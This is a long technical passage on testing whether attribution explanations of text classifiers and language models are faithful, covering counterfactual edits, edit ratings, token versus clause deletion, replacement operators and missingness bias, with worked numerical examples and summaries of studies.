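In some tests, every edit is meant to change the meaning. Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, asked a language model to classify a review and name its most important words. They then masked those words and asked the model to fill the gaps so that the review's sentiment flipped. The score is the share of reviews whose predicted label then changed. When GPT-4o named one word per film-review sentence, the score was 0.62 if they only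 asked for the word and 0.69 if they also showed the model a version of the sentence with the opposite sentiment.

The second method may have scored higher because it found words the model depended on more, or, just as plausibly, because it found words that are easier to turn into their opposites. We can't tell which from the score, because Tan and colleagues did not compare the chosen words with words that someone had marked without seeing the model's answer. The difference is also only 7 reviews out of 100.

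How much this inflates scores in practice is an open question and probably depends on the test. A test that mainly rewarded human-looking rationales would probably not produce the near-zero correlations found on e-SNLI. The effect could be large for a sentiment classifier and a test that rewrites adjectives.

### When the meaningful words are the right answer

However, a classifier may depend on the words that carry the meaning. If it does, an explanation that marks those words is correct, regardless of how the explainer found them. People build sentiment classifiers to respond to sentiment, so a test should not penalise an explanation for indicating that one does.

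Results from larger language models give the reply some support. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to make minimal edits to a text so that their own prediction would change. Averaged over three prompting methods, the smallest Llama model flipped its prediction for 4% of film reviews and the largest for 89%. The share of edits that fell on words in the human rationales also rose, from 33% to 50%. Across all the settings, model size had a correlation of 0.87 with the flip rate and 0.78 with the overlap with the human rationales.

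This fits the idea that larger models depend more on what people consider evidence, but it doesn't prove it, because larger models are also better at writing edits and the correlations compare whole settings, not individual texts. Half of the largest model's edits still fell outside the words that annotators had marked. Asking the models to name the key words first usually increased the overlap with human rationales but did not consistently increase the flip rate, so the prompt could make an explanation look more human without making it more faithful.

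The reply defends the explanation of one classifier on one set of texts, but it does not show that the explainer works. Suppose a second classifier has the same accuracy but depends on directors' names. A dictionary of sentiment words would produce the same highlights for both classifiers, and they would be wrong for the second. People often run explainers to find out which kind of classifier they have, as in the newsgroup example, where LIME exposed a dependence on message headers. An explainer that only marks meaningful words would miss any such dependence.

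### How to rate whether an edit alters the meaning

Someone has to rate edits to tell which ones preserve meaning, because the intention behind an edit is a poor guide. Tran asked a language model to judge 313 pairs of original and edited texts. The average share of "same meaning" verdicts was 0.67 for edits designed to be natural and preserve meaning, and 0.15 for a control group of edits that changed the content. The rate was 1.00 for formatting changes and 0.74 for word changes. Some of the low ratings reflect the judge's difficulty with unusual inputs, such as structured data, but a tester who assumed that all the edits preserved meaning would have had no warning that some may have changed it.

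Klein gives the most complete rating procedure. Two language models receive each pair of texts in random order, with no indication of which text was edited or what the edit should change. They rate whether the property of interest (sentiment, for example) is the same in both texts, whether either text is less than fluent, and whether anything else has changed. An edit counts as valid only if both models accept it. The set also includes placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms, to measure how much the score changes when the meaning stays the same.

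Klein then tested the judges on 529 pairs of restaurant reviews with human labels. One judge agreed with the human majority 92% of the time, about as often as a single human annotator did, and the other agreed 77 to 84% of the time. Requiring both judges to accept an edit raised the share of correct edits from 83% to 94%, but rejected half of the correct ones. Klein also planted errors in edits that the judges had already accepted. At most 8% of reversed opinions got past both judges, but 16 to 18% of changes in the strength of an opinion did, and one judge alone accepted 58 to 68% of those changes. The two judges agreed only poorly to moderately with each other.

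Replacing "not good" with "bad" keeps the label but makes the criticism stronger, and a sentiment classifier may react to that. Replacing a name can also change the meaning. When Klein swapped the group named in online comments, the judges rejected most of the edits, often because the swap had changed a claim about the group. A director's name is safe to replace only if nothing else in the review depends on who the director is.

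Language-model judges can also rate edits too highly. *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2025) had people and a language model rate machine-written edits that were supposed to reverse the sentiment of messages, many of which mixed languages. On average, people rated the clarity of the reversal 0.79, and the language model rated it 0.98. For naturalness, the ratings were 0.68 and 0.97. People should therefore rate at least a sample of the edits, without seeing the attribution scores or the classifier's output, and the tester should report how often the raters agreed.

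A practical rating form has two questions about each pair: "Would you give both texts the same label?" and "Does either text express the opinion more strongly?" Edits on which the raters disagree belong in a third group, because forcing them into one of the other two would blur the comparison between them.

### Matching the edits

With ratings in hand, the tester can compare like with like. The steps are as follows.

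1. Choose high-scored and low-scored tokens from the same text.
2. Write a meaning-preserving and a meaning-altering edit for each token where the language allows it. "Superb" can become "excellent" or "dreadful".
3. Have raters judge every edit without seeing the scores.
4. Pair each edit to a high-scored token with an edit to a low-scored token that has the same rating, the same word class and a similar frequency in the training data.
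5. Compare the flip rates within the pairs, and report the two kinds of edit separately.

Word class matters because sentiment explainers tend to rank adjectives highly, and replacing an adjective differs from replacing an article. Frequency matters because a rare word may change a model's output just by being rare. Making comparisons within one text also holds the model's initial confidence constant, which is useful because *The Illusion of Robustness* found somewhat larger changes on questions where the model was initially less certain.

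In the constructed example, matching reduces the apparent advantage of 33.6 points to 2 points for meaning-altering edits and 1 point for meaning-preserving ones. Detecting a 2-point advantage, such as a flip rate of 60% against 58%, with an 80% chance of success takes about 9,500 edits in each group if the edits are independent. With 500 in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points, which is small enough to show that matching removes most of the 33.6 points but too large to show that the explainer adds nothing.

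A drawback of matching is that, when the classifier does depend on meaning, an explainer gets no credit for correctly finding that meaningful words matter. A small matched advantage means that the scores add little to what a reader could have guessed, but the highlights may still be right. The raw and matched results measure different things, so both should be reported.

A more direct check focuses on tokens that may matter to the meaning but not to the classifier, or the reverse. The tester asks people to mark the words that carry the label, without showing them the classifier's output, and sets aside every token that both they and the explainer chose. This leaves tokens that only the explainer marked, such as "Marta Lind", and tokens that only the people marked, such as "not". The tester then edits both groups and compares how often the predictions flip. Editing the words that only people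 marked will change the meaning more often, which puts the explainer at a disadvantage. If the explainer's choices still flip more predictions, it has very probably picked up something about the model. If natural texts contain too few such tokens, the tester can plant a meaningless cue in the training data and check whether the explainer finds it.

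## Choosing the size of the edit: token, phrase or clause

Deleting one token leaves most of a review intact, but the result can be misleading when two parts of the review express the same opinion, or when two words affect the output only in combination. Deleting a whole clause avoids some of these errors, but it changes more of the text, so there are more possible reasons for any change in the output.

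### What single deletions miss

A sentiment classifier gives a 0.96 probability of being "positive" to this invented review: "I saw it on Friday. The acting is superb, and the script is brilliant." The probability is 0.95 without the clause about the acting and 0.94 without the clause about the script. Scores based on these separate deletions would be 0.01 and 0.02, so neither clause would seem to matter. But removing both leaves only "I saw it on Friday", which lowers the probability to 0.45 and flips the predicted label to "negative". Deleting one clause has little effect because the other is enough to keep the label "positive".

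The second invented review is "The film is not dull", which the classifier gives a probability of 0.80.

| Parts removed | Full text | Without the first | Without the second | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting clause, script clause | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| "not", "dull" | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Neither "not" nor "dull" supports "positive" by itself, although the separate scores suggest that both do, since deleting "not" lowers the probability by 0.75 and deleting "dull" lowers it by 0.50. Starting from "The film is", at 0.50, adding only "dull" lowers the probability to 0.05 and adding only "not" lowers it to 0.30, while adding the whole phrase "not dull" raises it.

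A simple calculation detects both problems:

interaction = drop without the first part + drop without the second part − drop without both

The result is 0.01 + 0.02 − 0.51 = −0.48 for the two clauses and 0.75 + 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.95 for "not dull". Zero would mean the separate effects add up. A negative value means the parts can substitute for each other, and a positive value means they depend on each other.

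Since a probability cannot exceed 1, two independent pieces of evidence can look like substitutes because the output is already near 1. The tester can check for this by repeating the calculation with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which have no upper limit. For the two clauses, the separate drops in log-odds are 0.23 and 0.43 and the joint drop is 3.38, so the limit on probability does not explain the redundancy.

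Checking every pair of tokens becomes impractical as texts get longer. A 20-token review has 190 pairs and a 300-token document has 44,850, but if the document has 15 clauses, it has only 105 pairs of clauses. Clauses may also be natural units for language models. *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models* (Kletz, Candito and Amsili, 2024) tested whether a model's internal representation of one token could be used to detect "not" elsewhere in the sentence. At the same distance from "not", detection was slightly more accurate for tokens inside the negated part of the sentence. Other words were also easier to detect from tokens in their own clause. This suggests that the models represent clauses in general, though it doesn't show that a classifier uses the information.

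### Redundancy in long documents

Redundancy is common enough in long documents to distort a test. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied benchmark questions about long PDFs where annotators had marked the location of the answer. For 19.5% of the questions in their main sample, the document repeated a required fact outside the marked location, often in a sentence restating a value from a chart. Among these questions, they took the ones a model had answered correctly, masked the marked location, and then masked every copy they had found. As a control, they masked facts that appeared in only one place.

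| Model | Questions | Still correct, marked location masked | Still correct, all known copies masked | Control: still correct, only location masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% | 11.4% |

The samples are small, but the pattern is the same in all four models. Masking one location usually leaves the answer unchanged when the document contains another copy of the information, while masking all the known copies changes many more answers. Even then, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 53.1% correctly, presumably from memory, by guessing, or from copies that nobody had found.

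Yuan and colleagues point out that when an input repeats a fact, masking one copy tests whether the model needs the fact in that location, while masking every copy tests whether the model depends on the fact at all. Neither edit can show which copy the model used. An explanation that highlights one of two equivalent clauses may therefore be correct even if deleting that clause has no effect.

The same problem arises when a model has learned the fact in training. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested ways to tell whether a language model had taken a claim from the supplied passages or from its training. Removing one passage at a time scored 0.541 to 0.667, and removing them all scored 0.619 to 0.751, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The larger edit worked better, but a model that can produce the claim from memory may not need any of the passages.

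### One token or half the text

Even without redundancy, deleting one token often makes little difference. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) compared how much accuracy BERT classifiers lost after deleting one token and after the random deletions LIME uses, which remove about half the tokens. They used film-review sentences (SST), sentence pairs (e-SNLI) and questions about paragraphs (MultiRC).

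| | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | about 20 | about 24 | about 299 |
| Accuracy on intact text | 87.83% | 90.92% | 69.10% |
| Loss with one token deleted | 3.52 points | 4.92 points | 1.10 points |
| Loss with one token replaced by BERT | 2.20 points | 4.86 points | 0.24 points |
| Loss with about half the tokens deleted | 16.38 points | 25.74 points | 17.85 points |

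One token is about 5% of an SST sentence but only 0.3% of a MultiRC text, which helps explain why the loss is smallest on MultiRC. These average losses show that a test based on single deletions often has to detect very small changes, though deleting a particular word could still have a large effect.

Removing half the words, as LIME does, destroys information and also produces very strange text, and either could explain the much larger losses. The accuracy figures cannot separate these effects. They also don't show what deleting a clause would do, because LIME removes words scattered throughout the text. Pham and colleagues suggest that replacing whole phrases might be more useful than replacing single words, because removing several neighbouring words has a larger effect.

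A longer edit can also leave more natural text than a shorter one. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) argues that deletion-based explainers often produce ungrammatical inputs. Deleting "superb" from the first review leaves "The acting is, and the script is brilliant", but deleting the whole clause and the "and" after it leaves "The script is brilliant". The number of deleted tokens is therefore a poor measure of how much an edit damages a text.

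### Five ways to change a clause

A tester can delete a clause, negate it, replace it, move it or add another. Each edit also changes something besides the content under test, so it needs a control edit that makes the same kind of change to a clause irrelevant to the verdict. The table uses the invented review "The story is gripping, the hero is Belgian, and the setting is Antwerp", in which each clause has four words and only the first expresses an opinion.

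| Change | Test edit | What else changes | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Remove "the story is gripping" | Length, position of later words, links between clauses, often the correct label | Remove "the hero is Belgian" |
| Negate | "The story is not gripping" | One extra word, agreement with the rest of the text, often the correct label | "The hero is not Belgian" |
| Replace | "The story is tedious" | Vocabulary, word frequency, often the correct label | "The hero is Norwegian" |
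| Add | Add "and the ending is clumsy" | Length, balance of opinion, sometimes the correct label | Add "and the costumes are blue" |
| Reorder | Swap the first and second clauses | Positions, pronouns and connectives, sometimes emphasis | Swap the second and third clauses |

Suppose negating the story clause lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.60 and negating the hero clause lowers it by 0.08. The difference, 0.52, is a better estimate of the story clause's effect than 0.60, because the classifier may react to the word "not" wherever it appears. The deletion control in the table matches length but not position, so the tester should also try the review with the two clauses swapped.

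Reordering clauses can change the emphasis, even though every word stays in the text. "The story is slow, but the acting is superb" sounds more favourable than "The acting is superb, but the story is slow". Moving a clause can also separate a pronoun from the name it refers to.

None of these controls removes the difference in meaning, so the tester still needs the ratings and matched comparisons from the previous section. Using several control clauses is also better than using one, because the classifier may depend on a clause that seems neutral to a reader.

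Coherence is hardest to preserve in documents whose parts refer to one another. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a benchmark of models' legal reasoning, alters contracts by omitting essential language, making terms ambiguous or inconsistent, and putting a clause in several places with conflicting implications. These edits contradict other sections of the contract. If someone used them to test an explanation, the contradiction itself could change the output, so the control edit should create a similar contradiction about a term irrelevant to the question.

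In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) classify units of text before running any model. They used 53 linguistics puzzles in which solvers work out an unfamiliar language from about 16 translated examples. For each example, they counted the questions that need a word found only in that example. In a Pali puzzle, for instance, only one example contains *hoti* ("is"), and two questions need it. By this count, 46 of the 53 puzzles have at least one such load-bearing example.

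They made two versions of each puzzle, one without the example that the most questions depended on and one without a randomly chosen example. The three language models they tested often answered correctly even in the first version. Removing an example that no question depends on would be a stricter control, because a random choice can remove one that some questions need. The count of questions that depend on each example is also only approximate, since a solver may infer a missing word from related forms.

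### Tests that remove sentences

In *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction*, Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) applied sentence deletion to models that predict whether Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court will approve or dismiss a case. In 108 cases, three legal experts marked which parts of the facts supported the judgment, opposed it or were neutral. They could mark parts of a sentence separately, because one sentence can contain both supporting and opposing facts. For 74 of the cases, the team then removed one to four passages with the same mark and recorded the change in the model's confidence.

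They inferred that the removed text had supported the prediction if confidence fell, and had opposed it if confidence rose. They compared these inferences with the experts' marks using F1, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 100. Across six kinds of model and three languages, F1 was 11 to 49 for supporting text, 4 to 19 for neutral text and below 4 for opposing text. They concluded that the models rely on different factors from the experts.

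The scores are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they seem. The inferred label depended only on the sign of the change, so a neutral sentence counted as supporting or opposing even if removing it barely moved the confidence. Opposing text made up only 328 of about 28,700 edited cases, so a high F1 on it is hard to reach. Santosh and colleagues acknowledge that a better measure would consider the size of the change. Their data would allow such a measure, because the neutral passages can serve as controls. A tester could check whether removing supporting text lowers confidence more than removing neutral text of the same length from the same case.

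In a separate test, they replaced the name of the lower court that had heard the case. The name is about 7 words long, in documents that average 350, but replacing it changed the predicted outcome in 0.1 to 4.9% of cases, depending on the model and language. So a short phrase can affect the prediction even in a long legal text, and a test that edits only whole sentences might not isolate that effect. *COCKATIEL* (2023), which explains text classifiers by masking words or whole clauses, recommends trying several sizes because finer explanations can be harder to interpret.

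For language models that generate text, the tester can remove sentences from the prompt and check whether the new output still conveys a given sentence from the original output. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, did this with short biographies written from lists of facts. They measured how strongly the new text implied the original output sentence, first with only the selected facts in the prompt and then with only the others. They call the second score comprehensiveness. A lower score is better, which is the reverse of the ERASER definition.

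For Llama 3.1 8B, the facts chosen by their explainer preserved the target sentence with a score of 0.620, and the remaining facts scored 0.512, a gap of 0.108. LIME's gap was 0.131 and random selection's was −0.244. However, the test kept every sentence to which an explainer gave a positive score, so explainers could select different numbers of sentences. An explainer that selects more sentences has an advantage on both measures, because it keeps more of the prompt in the first test and removes more in the second. A fair comparison would have every explainer select the same number of sentences or tokens.

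### Do models agree more about sentences?

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked whether an explanation of one language model also holds for another. They gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages, deleted one sentence at a time from the prompt, and recorded the change in each model's log-odds. For each pair of models they calculated r², the share of the variation in one model's changes that a linear fit to the other's explains. The median r² was .451 for sentences and .168 for single words.

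These figures measure agreement between models, not the correctness of an explanation. If two models depend on different words, accurate explanations of them should disagree. Models may also agree for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Deleting the question, for example, moved both models away from their original answers. For prompts where the models had given the same answers, Chlenski's team shuffled scores among segments with the same role and position, and an r² of .175 remained. With only the passage sentences, r² was .404 before shuffling and .017 after, so most of the agreement on those sentences depends on their content.

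*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes the same effect of removing the question, and warns that this effect can give the question most of the credit even when the informative evidence is elsewhere. Deleting an instruction or a question is therefore a poor control for deleting a piece of evidence.

Agreement on words was just as low among models that give identical results every time, so random variation between runs does not explain why it is lower than agreement on sentences. One possible reason is that single-word effects are small and depend on details of each model. The higher agreement on sentences helps someone who wants to apply an explanation of an open model to a closed one, but it is not evidence that sentence scores are more faithful.

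### Turning token scores into clause scores

Many explainers score tokens, so a tester who wants to edit phrases or clauses has to combine the token scores, usually by taking their sum, mean or maximum. Suppose the phrase "superb acting" has token scores of 0.40 and 0.10, and each token in a twelve-token clause has a score of 0.05. The clause ranks higher by sum (0.60 to 0.50), but the phrase ranks higher by mean (0.25 to 0.05) and by maximum (0.40 to 0.05).

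A clause's length affects its rank even if the token scores are pure noise. Suppose each token's score is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a clause's score is the sum of its token scores, its standard deviation is 1.7 for three tokens and 3.5 for twelve, so long clauses tend to take both the highest and the lowest ranks. If it is the mean, the standard deviations are 0.58 and 0.29, so short clauses tend to take those ranks instead. If it is the maximum, long clauses tend to rank higher, because more draws give more chances of a high score. The expected maximum is 0.85 for three tokens and 1.63 for twelve.

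Published methods differ in how they combine token scores within a sentence. Rezaee and colleagues summed the scores from token-level explainers over each sentence of the prompt. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) averages token values over each sentence of a model's answer. It then summarises the effects of removing different passages by their maximum, their mean and the average of the top two, because a claim can depend on several passages.

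In generated text, each output token has its own set of scores for the prompt, so one must also choose how to combine them. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, argue that the usual method, summing the scores, treats all output tokens as equally important and ignores how earlier output influences later output. Their alternative traces influence from the prompt through the intermediate tokens.

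Combining token scores cannot recover an interaction that is missing from them. For "not dull", deleting each word separately lowered the probability by 0.75 and 0.50. These drops add up to 1.25, but a probability cannot fall by more than 1, and deleting the whole phrase lowered it by 0.30. To test a claim about a clause, the tester should delete the whole clause and compare the result with deleting a control clause of the same length. If two clauses seem to repeat each other, the tester should also delete them together.

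## Choosing what replaces the removed words

A tester who removes words from an input also has to choose what, if anything, replaces them. Deleting a word shortens the text, a mask token adds a symbol that may be missing from the training data, and a sampled word can change what the text says. Each option changes more than the word under test, so the same explanation can get a different score with each one.

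### Seven replacement operators

BERT and most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding and keeps track of the token's position. Its attention layers then mix information between tokens. A replacement operator can act on the text, the embeddings or the attention. The table shows what each operator does when the tester removes "superb" from "A superb film about grief".

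| Operator | What the model receives | What changes besides the loss of the word |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "A film about grief" | Length, and the position of every later word |
| Mask or unknown token | "A (mask) film about grief" | A symbol that ordinary text does not contain |
| Zero embedding | The full sentence, with zeros as the embedding of "superb" | An embedding that belongs to no word |
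| Blocked attention | The full sentence, but other tokens get no information from "superb" | The attention that the remaining tokens receive |
| Word from a language model | "A moving film about grief" | New content that fits the context |
| Word from other texts | "A Tuesday film about grief" | New content that may not fit |
| Rewritten passage | "A dreary film about grief" | New content, often chosen to change the label |

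Blocking attention to a removed token resembles deleting it, except that the remaining tokens keep their original positions, as Hase and colleagues explain in their supplement to *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods*. Their version sets the attention on the removed token to zero and rescales the other attention weights to add up to one.

Replacing a word with a single mask token can also shift the positions of later tokens, if the software had split that word into several. *COFT* (2026), a method for making language models' reasoning fairer, avoids this by using one mask for each removed token. It masks sensitive words because deleting them disturbs the syntax and swapping one identity for another introduces a new attribute. Walker and Ewetz instead replace removed sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, which normally mark where a text stops and so may have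 an effect of their own.

Zeroing embeddings also has a "soft" version, meant to make the edited inputs less strange. According to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026), the soft sufficiency test keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score and sets the rest to zero. This favours explainers that give high scores in general. Suppose one explainer scores three tokens 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another scores them 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09. The rankings are the same, but the first explainer keeps 60% of the tokens on average and the second 42%, so the first will tend to do better on sufficiency.

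Huang and Chan correct this by raising each explainer's scores to the power that makes their average equal a chosen value. In the example, squaring the first set of scores produces the second, so the two explainers would tie. This makes the comparison fairer, but every random draw still contains tokens with all-zero embeddings, so the input may be as strange as before.

### Lost information or strange input?

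Most of these operators can produce an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the inputs the model was trained on. Hooker and colleagues (2019) pointed out that this makes a drop in performance ambiguous, because it may result from removing information the model needed or from the input being unfamiliar.

Hase and colleagues call this the most concrete argument in a long line of similar concerns, but they object that nothing is ambiguous about a single, fixed model. The tester replaced some words, and that changed the prediction. The edited text would have been familiar only to a model trained on different data, which would be a different model.

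This objection shows that the edit caused the change, but a tester usually wants to know which part of the edit caused it. That question makes sense for a fixed model too. If deleting "superb" lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.35 and masking it lowers the probability by 0.80, losing the word cannot fully explain both results.

Hase and colleagues make a stronger argument. People expect an importance score to reflect what the model has learned from its data to treat as evidence. But when an edited input is unlike anything in the data, the output depends heavily on the random numbers that training started from, the order of the examples, and the model prior, meaning the tendencies that the designer's choices build in before training. People then take the explanation to mean something it doesn't, which Hase and colleagues call social misalignment, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg.

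One example is a BERT classifier trained on a sentiment dictionary, where each text is a single word. To measure how much a word matters, the tester replaces it with the mask token, so every edited text is the same single mask. Because the dictionary contains no masks, the training data doesn't determine the classifier's output for that input.

Suppose two such classifiers differ only in their random starting numbers, and both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If the first gives the mask 0.90 and the second gives it 0.20, the word's importance is 0.05 in the first and 0.75 in the second. Comprehensiveness would differ just as much, because it uses the same subtraction.

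The tester can check the chosen operator by applying it to every word in a text and recording the model's output. If a fully masked review still gets 0.90 for "positive", masking can reveal little about why the model labelled other reviews positive.

### Which operators disturb a classifier least?

To compare operators, Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, on film-review sentences (SST-2) and on pairs of sentences (SNLI), using ten random seeds for each combination. They used each of five operators to remove a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens, and measured how much accuracy fell. They reasoned that, with the same amount of text missing, a larger fall indicates a stranger input.

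Of the operators compared, the mask token and blocked attention did best. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best operator by up to 1.61 points for BERT and up to 5.48 points for RoBERTa. On SST-2, zero embedding was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token for BERT, and deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than blocked attention for RoBERTa. The mask token may work well for BERT because BERT was originally trained to predict masked words, so even a classifier with no masks in its task data has been trained on masks.

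The fifth operator, input marginalization, averaged the model's predictions over words sampled from a language model. It was often more than 10 points worse than the best operator, but a sampled word can be natural and still suggest the wrong label, so the gap doesn't show that sampled words make stranger text. The comparison was also uneven because, according to the supplement, the other operators used a majority vote over ten random selections of tokens for each text, while marginalization used only one selection because it was so slow.

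A more direct check is possible when the tester can leave out a whole part of the input. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* with models that answer questions about images. They removed every image token with each of six operators, then compared the model's answers with those it gave when the input had no image. On a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, where zero means identical, blocked attention scored 0.37, while the other five operators, which included black, grey and blurred pixels, scored 1.38 to 3.27.

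The choice of operator barely changed the team's ranking of 100 questions by how much the model relied on language instead of the image. The ranking from each alternative had a correlation of at least 0.947 with the ranking from blocked attention. However, the average reliance score was −0.330 with blocked attention and −0.608 with average embeddings. A threshold set with one operator may therefore be wrong for another, even if the questions stay in the same order. Rankings of explainers may be less stable than these rankings of questions.

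A tester can run the same check on text by blocking a whole passage in a prompt and comparing the output with the output from a prompt written without that passage. The check works only for parts that the prompt reads naturally without, which rules out most single words.

### Training the model on incomplete texts

Hase and colleagues' own remedy is to train the classifier on incomplete texts. For each training example, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. In the dictionary example, the classifier would then see masks labelled "positive" and masks labelled "negative". If the dictionary contained equal numbers of each, the classifier should learn to give a mask about 0.50 whatever its starting numbers, and the importance of "superb" would be about 0.45 in both classifiers.

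Accuracy on intact texts fell slightly, by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. The largest loss was 1.46 points, and one dataset showed a gain of 0.06. Accuracy on incomplete texts was up to 22.9 points higher than with ordinary training, and most of the differences between operators disappeared. Hase and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the method removes all influence of the random seed and the model prior.

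The training also changed the explainers' scores, usually for the worse, and reversed a ranking on SNLI. Hase and colleagues suggest that strange inputs make the tests easier to pass because they make it easier to find a set of words that pushes the model's confidence close to 0 or 1. The explainers compared include Anchors, which looks for a set of words that almost always preserves the prediction.

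| Explainer | Sufficiency, ordinary training | Sufficiency, trained on incomplete texts |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 11.93 | 30.96 |
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 |

The values are percentage points, and lower is better. Anchors is 8 points better with ordinary training and about 4 points worse with the new training. Some of this reversal may come from a real difference between the models, since the new training can change which words a model uses. The results therefore don't show which explainer was better for the original model.

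Another gap in the training was that it never removed less than half of the tokens, while the comprehensiveness test removed as little as 5%. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, close this gap by masking tokens in half of the examples in each batch, at a rate drawn at random from 0 to 100%. To check whether the masked texts in the test are familiar to the model, they record its internal activations on randomly masked texts and test statistically whether the activations on texts masked according to an explanation differ.

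This check is useful because the words removed on the basis of an explanation are not random, and a review without its adjectives may be stranger than one without a random tenth of its words. However, Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that such a test can detect strange inputs but can never prove that inputs are familiar. They also found that explainers that use masking became consistently more faithful on these models, though those explainers mask words just as the test does.

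Both methods measure the model the tester has just trained, whereas tests that retrain after removing the highlighted words measure a substitute model. For a model already in use, this advantage disappears unless its owner is willing to replace it with the newly trained one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* requires that training prepare a model for the edits, and argues that perturbation methods fail this requirement because the reference input is out-of-distribution. If nobody can retrain the model, the tester has to look for the resulting bias in its outputs.

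### When blanks favour one label

Strange inputs can push a model's predictions towards particular labels, an effect called missingness bias. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* by blacking out parts of photographs and giving them to ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. With half of each picture missing, predictions that had been spread evenly over many classes concentrated on a few that were unrelated to the pictures, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The model seemed to be classifying the blanks, since a grid of black squares looks a bit like a crossword.

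The bias made explanations of ResNet-50 almost impossible to evaluate. Jain and colleagues blacked out the regions that LIME had ranked highest and counted how often the prediction changed. They repeated the test with LIME explanations of two other models and with random explanations, and all four sets changed the predictions at about the same rate. LIME's explanations also depended on the fill colour. Across the eight colours the team tried, the top regions agreed little more than random selections did.

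Dropping image patches instead of colouring them avoided most of these problems in a transformer that processes images as separate patches. LIME's explanation of that model then clearly beat the other three. The remaining patches keep their position information, so the closest equivalent for text is blocking attention to the removed words rather than deleting them. Training ResNet-50 on pictures with missing parts also made the explanations distinguishable. These results come from images, and the effect may be quite different in size for text.

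The usual measure of the bias compares how often the model predicts each label before and after the edits. Write p for a label's share of predictions on intact texts and q for its share on texts with randomly chosen words removed. Then

missingness bias = the sum, over labels, of q × ln(q / p)

If a classifier labels half of the intact reviews negative and 80% of the edited ones, the bias is 0.8 × ln(1.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.4) = 0.19. A bias of zero means the shares have not changed, although individual predictions may still have switched in both directions.

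Suppose blanks lower the probability of "positive" by 0.20 regardless of which words they replace. Comprehensiveness then rises by 0.20 for reviews the model labelled positive and falls by 0.20 for those it labelled negative. If the model labels 80% of the test reviews positive, the average score rises by 0.80 × 0.20 − 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.12 for every explainer, including a random one. Reporting results separately for each predicted label would expose the problem without further experiments.

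Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose correcting the outputs and leaving the model as it is. Their method, MCal, takes the model's raw scores for the labels, z, and replaces them with

corrected scores = W × z + b

where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. A two-label classifier needs only six numbers. MCal chooses them so that the corrected output for an edited input matches, as far as possible, the label that the model predicted for the intact input. Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each share of removed features, because the bias usually depends on how much is missing.

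In tests on eight medical datasets of images, exam questions and tables, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining the whole model did. Retraining did better on brain scans, and it usually beat a version of MCal that used one correction for all removal rates. MCal did not reduce accuracy on intact inputs, and fitting a correction took at most a few seconds in the timing runs. MCal needs the model's raw scores, which some commercial models do not provide.

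The evidence that MCal improves explanations is weaker. On the brain scans, LIME and SHAP got better sufficiency scores after the correction. But MCal is designed to make the output for an incomplete input match the original prediction, and sufficiency measures how closely they match, so the scores could improve even if the explanations had become no more accurate. The correction also reduced the effect of removing the top-ranked features. Sridhar and colleagues count this as greater robustness, but it also lowers comprehensiveness, for which a higher score is better. A tester can use MCal to remove a bias towards one label, but should compare explainers with each other on the corrected model rather than compare each explainer's scores before and after the correction.

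### Fluent replacements for language models

Models that predict the next token, such as GPT-2, don't learn to fill in masks, so masked text may be especially unlike their training data. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) uses a second language model as an editor to write fluent replacements.

The editor learns to restore missing words by training on labelled texts with 5 to 50% of the tokens masked, and it receives the label along with each text. The test masks the 10% of tokens that an explainer ranks highest and gives the editor a different label, usually the opposite one. The editor fills the gaps, and the model under test classifies the result. If the prediction has not flipped, the test masks another 10% of the tokens, up to 50% in total. An explainer's score is the average share of tokens masked, and lower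 is better.

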